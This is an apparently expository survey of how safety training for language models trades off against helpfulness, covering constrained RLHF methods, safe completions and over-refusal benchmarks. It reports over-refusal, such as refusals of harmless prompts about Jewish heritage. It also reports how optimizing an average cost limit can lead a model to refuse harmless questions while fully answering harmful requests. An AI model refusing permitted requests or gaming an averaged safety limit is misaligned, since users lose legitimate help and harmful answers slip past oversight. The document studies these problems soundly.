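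*Safe Transformer* (2026) builds the separation into the network by adding an explicit safety bit to Llama-3.2-1B. On one set of harmful questions, attacks succeeded 27.3 percent of the time against the original model, 10.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers, and 6.4 percent with the safety bit. But one of the four kinds of attack succeeded more often against the model with the safety bit (20.4 percent) than against the ordinary fine-tuned model (5.8 percent).

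Scores on ARC-Easy, a science test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, were 1 to 4 points lower than the original model's. The paper mentions its narrow training data when discussing these scores, so the fine-tuning, rather than the bit, may have caused the loss. Telling the two apart would require capability scores for a model trained the same way without the bit.

Developers can also try to confine hazardous knowledge to a reserved set of weights, which they delete after training. Text about the hazardous subject updates only those weights, while other text updates the rest. If the reserved set held 5 percent of the weights, the developer would pay to train the whole network but release one that was 5 percent smaller. Some knowledge of neighboring subjects might also end up in the reserved weights and be deleted with them. That loss would be a failure of the learner, since the safety goal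 did not require it.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

A model cannot memorize text it was not trained on, so developers can also remove hazardous documents before pretraining. This changes the training signal but not the architecture. How much it harms other skills depends largely on what the filter removes by mistake. Suppose 1 percent of the text is hazardous, and the filter removes 95 percent of it but also 5 percent of everything else. The filter then discards 5.9 percent of the text, more than four-fifths of it harmless. Reducing the error rate on harmless text to 0.5 percent would cut the total discarded to about 1.4 percent. The developer can replace the lost text with other documents, but the filter's mistakes will probably be concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous one.

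*Alignment Pretraining* avoids this problem by adding synthetic documents to the pretraining mix instead of removing text. The documents are meant to give the model better behavior from the start, and the paper reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. However, adding documents does not remove dangerous knowledge.

Lower scores in the filtered subject itself can be a property of the task. Suppose a biology test has 1,000 questions, of which 50 require the filtered knowledge. If accuracy on those 50 falls from 90 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing, the overall score drops by 3.25 points even though the model is no worse at the other 950. If the safety goal is for the model not to have this knowledge, every learner that meets the goal loses those points, so the task accounts for them. Any loss on the other 950 questions comes from the filter or the learner. But if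 the goal is only to keep the knowledge from malicious users, the task does not require withholding it from a vetted microbiologist.

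## Different ways to state the safety requirement for language models

The wording of a safety goal affects how large the alignment tax has to be, as the microbiologist's case shows. A developer can penalize harm in the reward, limit average harm, or forbid harm in every answer. The developer can also judge either the user's request or the model's reply. Each choice changes which behavior counts as safe enough, so the tax can change even if the model and the training method stay the same.

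### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, raters choose the answer they prefer overall, so each rater has to decide how much harm outweighs how much help. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked raters to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and to label each answer safe or unsafe. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C learned from the harm rankings and labels. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training then maximizes the average reward under the limit

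E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. This is a constrained problem like those in the robot benchmarks, and the researchers solved it with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89 percent of comparisons. This gain does not establish a negative tax, because Alpaca-7B had no earlier preference training, and training for helpfulness alone might have improved it even more. They do not report tests of knowledge or reasoning.

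To test the value of scoring helpfulness and safety separately, the Safe RLHF paper also collected overall preferences for the same first-round answers. Raters agreed with one another 61.65 percent of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. The model trained on overall preferences became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Training on overall preferences can therefore leave a model less safe, partly because raters agree on them less often, which makes the training signal noisier.

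### Finding the right price in advance

Dai and colleagues also tried keeping the two models and subtracting the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. They tested seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved performance on both goals, but less than the adjusted multiplier did.

In theory, a fixed weight should be enough. When there is no duality gap, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy at one particular price. The KL penalty even removes the tie that troubled the two-route agent. Suppose the reference copy takes each route half of the time and β is 1. At price λ, the best probability of taking the risky route is then

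p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ − 4)).

This probability falls smoothly as λ rises and equals the permitted 0.25 at λ = 5.10. The extra loss with the fixed weights came from the learner. It may have arisen because none of the seven weights was close enough to the right value, or because training at a fixed weight stopped short of the best policy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculated the price before training. They minimized

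D(λ) = β E[ log E₀ exp((r + λh) / β) ],

where r is an answer's reward and h is the amount by which its safety exceeds the requirement. The inner average E₀ is over the reference model's answers to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. Evaluating D requires only answers that the reference model has already written, in this case 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B once at each of several prices. The calculation predicted the trained models' safety well, and the models nearly met their limits. Higher prices still made them safer and less helpful, so finding the right price did not remove the trade-off.

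The calculation assumes a learner that can represent any policy. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that one-shot methods therefore miss the best policy a real network can represent. They proved that their own iterative method finds an optimal policy up to a gap caused by the network's limited flexibility.

Other methods reduce the computing part of the tax. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes. It leaves the model's weights fixed, so it cannot cause forgetting.

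### Multiplier instability in language models

The multiplier can also become unstable when the learner is a language model. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. With the standard update, the model had become less safe by the end of training. With their "optimistic" update, it met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety in later tests.

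If the standard rule would change log λ by gₜ in round t, the optimistic rule changes it by 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. Over many rounds, these changes add up to the sum of all the standard changes plus the latest one again. That extra term is in effect the proportional control that damped oscillations in the robot experiments.

Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard update unstable. Their experiment shows that instability can make a 7-billion-parameter model less safe and less helpful, but not how often this happens with ordinary settings. Zhang and colleagues say that such methods often fail to converge. Safe RLHF still reached its low rate of harmful answers with an adjusted multiplier, so the instability does not always ruin the result.

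### A penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid adjusting the multiplier altogether. Their method maximizes

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

with λ fixed. In the two-route example with λ = 10 and no KL penalty, this score rises by 4 per unit of p up to 0.25 and falls by 6 per unit beyond it. The highest point is exactly at the limit, where the reward is 7, and it stays there for any λ above 4. The developer therefore needs a price that is high enough, not one that is exactly right.

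Human raters compared the new model's answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new model's answers 59.5 percent of the time for harmlessness and 54.4 percent for helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these safety judgments relied on the cost model used to train the new model.

The penalty may not be the main reason for these gains, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They argue that ranking answers by harm distorts the scores, since one of two harmless answers must still rank as more harmful. Five answers to a prompt produce ten such comparisons but only five safety labels. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the old cost model classified 94 as safe, while the new one classified 786 as safe. Experts agreed with the new model on 714 of those 786. Dai and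 colleagues had found their cost models 85 to 96 percent accurate on their own data, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the data. A cost model that classifies safe answers as harmful is like the faulty sensor in the two-route example, so the resulting loss comes from the training signal.

### A safe average with unsafe answers

This method is called "certifiable", but like Safe RLHF, it limits only the average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful.

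Adding helpfulness scores shows why training might prefer this outcome:

| Prompt | Answer | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | Full answer | 4 | −2 |
| Harmless question | Refusal | 1 | −10 |
| Harmful request | Full answer | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful request | Safe answer | 2 | −1 |

Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Fully answering both prompts exceeds the limit, because the average cost is 1.5. Refusing the harmless question and fully answering the harmful request meets the limit, with an average helpfulness of 5.5. Fully answering the harmless question and giving a safe answer to the harmful request also meets the limit, but with an average helpfulness of only 3. A perfect optimizer would therefore choose the first of these two combinations, although the second is the sensible one. This cannot happen in the robot benchmarks when the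 limit is zero, because a robot's cost is never negative, so safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones.

If every answer must meet the limit, the sensible combination is the best one available. Average helpfulness falls from 5.5 to 3, so the measured tax rises by 2.5, even though the user with the harmless question is better off. The increase comes entirely from counting help with a harmful request as performance.

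Peng, Guo and colleagues propose RePO, which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The average of these values is zero only if no answer is harmful. Their results include SACPO, a relative of DPO that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
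| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Alpaca-7B's average cost far below zero, yet more than 9 percent of its answers were still unsafe, as expected from safety compensation. RePO's models were safer and scored higher for helpfulness. They also met Safe RLHF's looser requirement, a limit on average cost, so a higher helpfulness score was possible under that requirement. At least part of the Safe RLHF models' helpfulness loss therefore came from the learner. The helpfulness and cost scores come from the same scoring models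 that guided the training. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers as safe, but it also ranked RePO first.

Even an average limit can be hard to verify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method that does. Such a guarantee requires a margin for error. Suppose a developer wants 95 percent confidence that at most 3 percent of a model's answers are harmful. In a sample of 1,000 answers, no more than about 2.2 percent may be harmful. In a sample of 100,000, the maximum rises to about 2.9 percent. A larger test can therefore reduce the alignment tax by letting the model be less cautious.

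### Reasoning about a written policy

Developers can also change what counts as a violation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two approaches used at OpenAI. The earlier one, deliberative alignment, trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 to apply a written safety policy. A reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then runs SFT on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that the trained model has to recall the policy itself, and follows this with reinforcement learning.

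Under deliberative alignment, the model decided whether to comply or refuse. o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, then refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. It explicitly cited the policy in its reasoning for the refusal. Reasoning about a policy does not prevent this inconsistency if the policy is to sort requests by apparent intent.

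### Judging the answer

Safe-completion training keeps the policy reasoning but judges the answer. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational details, or decline and suggest a safe alternative. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer to a risky question might have h = 1 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and general guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. Because the reward applies to each answer separately, caution on one prompt cannot offset harm on another. The product is still not a strict limit, since a borderline answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 earns as much as a perfectly safe answer that is half as helpful.

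Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
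|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automatic graders scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness, rated from 1 to 4 for safe answers only, rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious requests probably reflects better refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3.

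On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the two controlled models were equally safe, and safe completions raised helpfulness by about half a point. Graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

The controlled results are good evidence that refusal training had caused a loss that safety did not require. But OpenAI had also loosened its rules on illicit behavior to permit general information that a model previously had to refuse, so the results do not separate the effects of the new reward from those of the new policy. The human safety ratings are reassuring because they did not depend on either version of the policy.

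### How over-refusal is measured

Over-refusal tests usually report the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes five such tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and points out that they mainly score each prompt on its own. They can therefore miss a model that answers a question in one wording and refuses it in another.

The score also depends on how researchers detect refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) checked the openings of answers against a list of standard refusal phrases. On 913 of OR-Bench's hardest prompts, it counted refusals in 1.33 percent of Mistral-7B's answers before safety training and 1.86 percent after. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used a language model as the judge on a 1,000-prompt version of the same test. It reported refusal rates of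 66 percent with its own method, LPA, and 99 percent with another method, LAT. The papers tested different models, so the detector may not explain the whole gap between their results. LPA and LAT produced about equal resistance to harmful requests, so LAT's additional refusals were not necessary for that level of safety.

### Whether safer models refuse more harmless requests

XSTest and OR-Bench, both published in 2024, found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, as *PowerBench* (2026) recounts. In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas, in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no such link across 21 open models. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, where a trade-off would produce a clearly negative number. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

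| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful content on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, so at least 10 of the 11 percentage points of Llama's over-refusal were unnecessary for its level of safety on this test. The comparison with Falcon is less clear, because Falcon produced no harmful content, and a requirement to produce none might justify some extra refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two language-model judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful content.

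An overall correlation can hide a trade-off that individual developers still face. Airavata did badly on both measures and Qwen did well on both, which pulls the correlation away from the negative value that a trade-off would produce. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall correlation between safety violations and over-refusal (−0.099) among 72 models that gave instructions to a health-care robot. But within families of models that rarely broke the rules, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

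In September 2026, *SSP-Bench* still found a strong correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal. The studies probably disagree partly because they define safety differently. *SSP-Bench* interprets its result as a link between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, and a model that is quick to refuse would do both. Al Hasan and Biswas instead counted harmful content, so a model could answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing. The studies also tested different models and prompts. They show that a high refusal rate is a poor substitute for measuring harm directly, but they don't establish that the link weakened between 2024 and 2026.

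### Misleading appearances and real dual use

Many refused requests are plainly harmless to a careful reader. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to "harmful-gradient coupling" in training. A model with better judgment can answer such requests without helping anyone do harm.

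A dual-use request is different because the same information can help both a legitimate user and an attacker. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures for the pyrotechnics question and suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist for suppliers instead. That is more useful to a professional than a bare refusal, but it still leaves out the calculation. As in the example of identical requests, better judgment alone cannot provide the missing help if the model has no further information about the user.

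The size of the unavoidable loss then depends on how much risk the requirement allows. Pandit and colleagues labeled an answer unsafe if it contained anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent. The test in OpenAI's revised policy is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and the policy permits a broad overview of how car thieves operate. That overview could count as unsafe under the stricter definition. If it did, every learner that met the requirement would have to withhold it, even from a car owner worried about theft.
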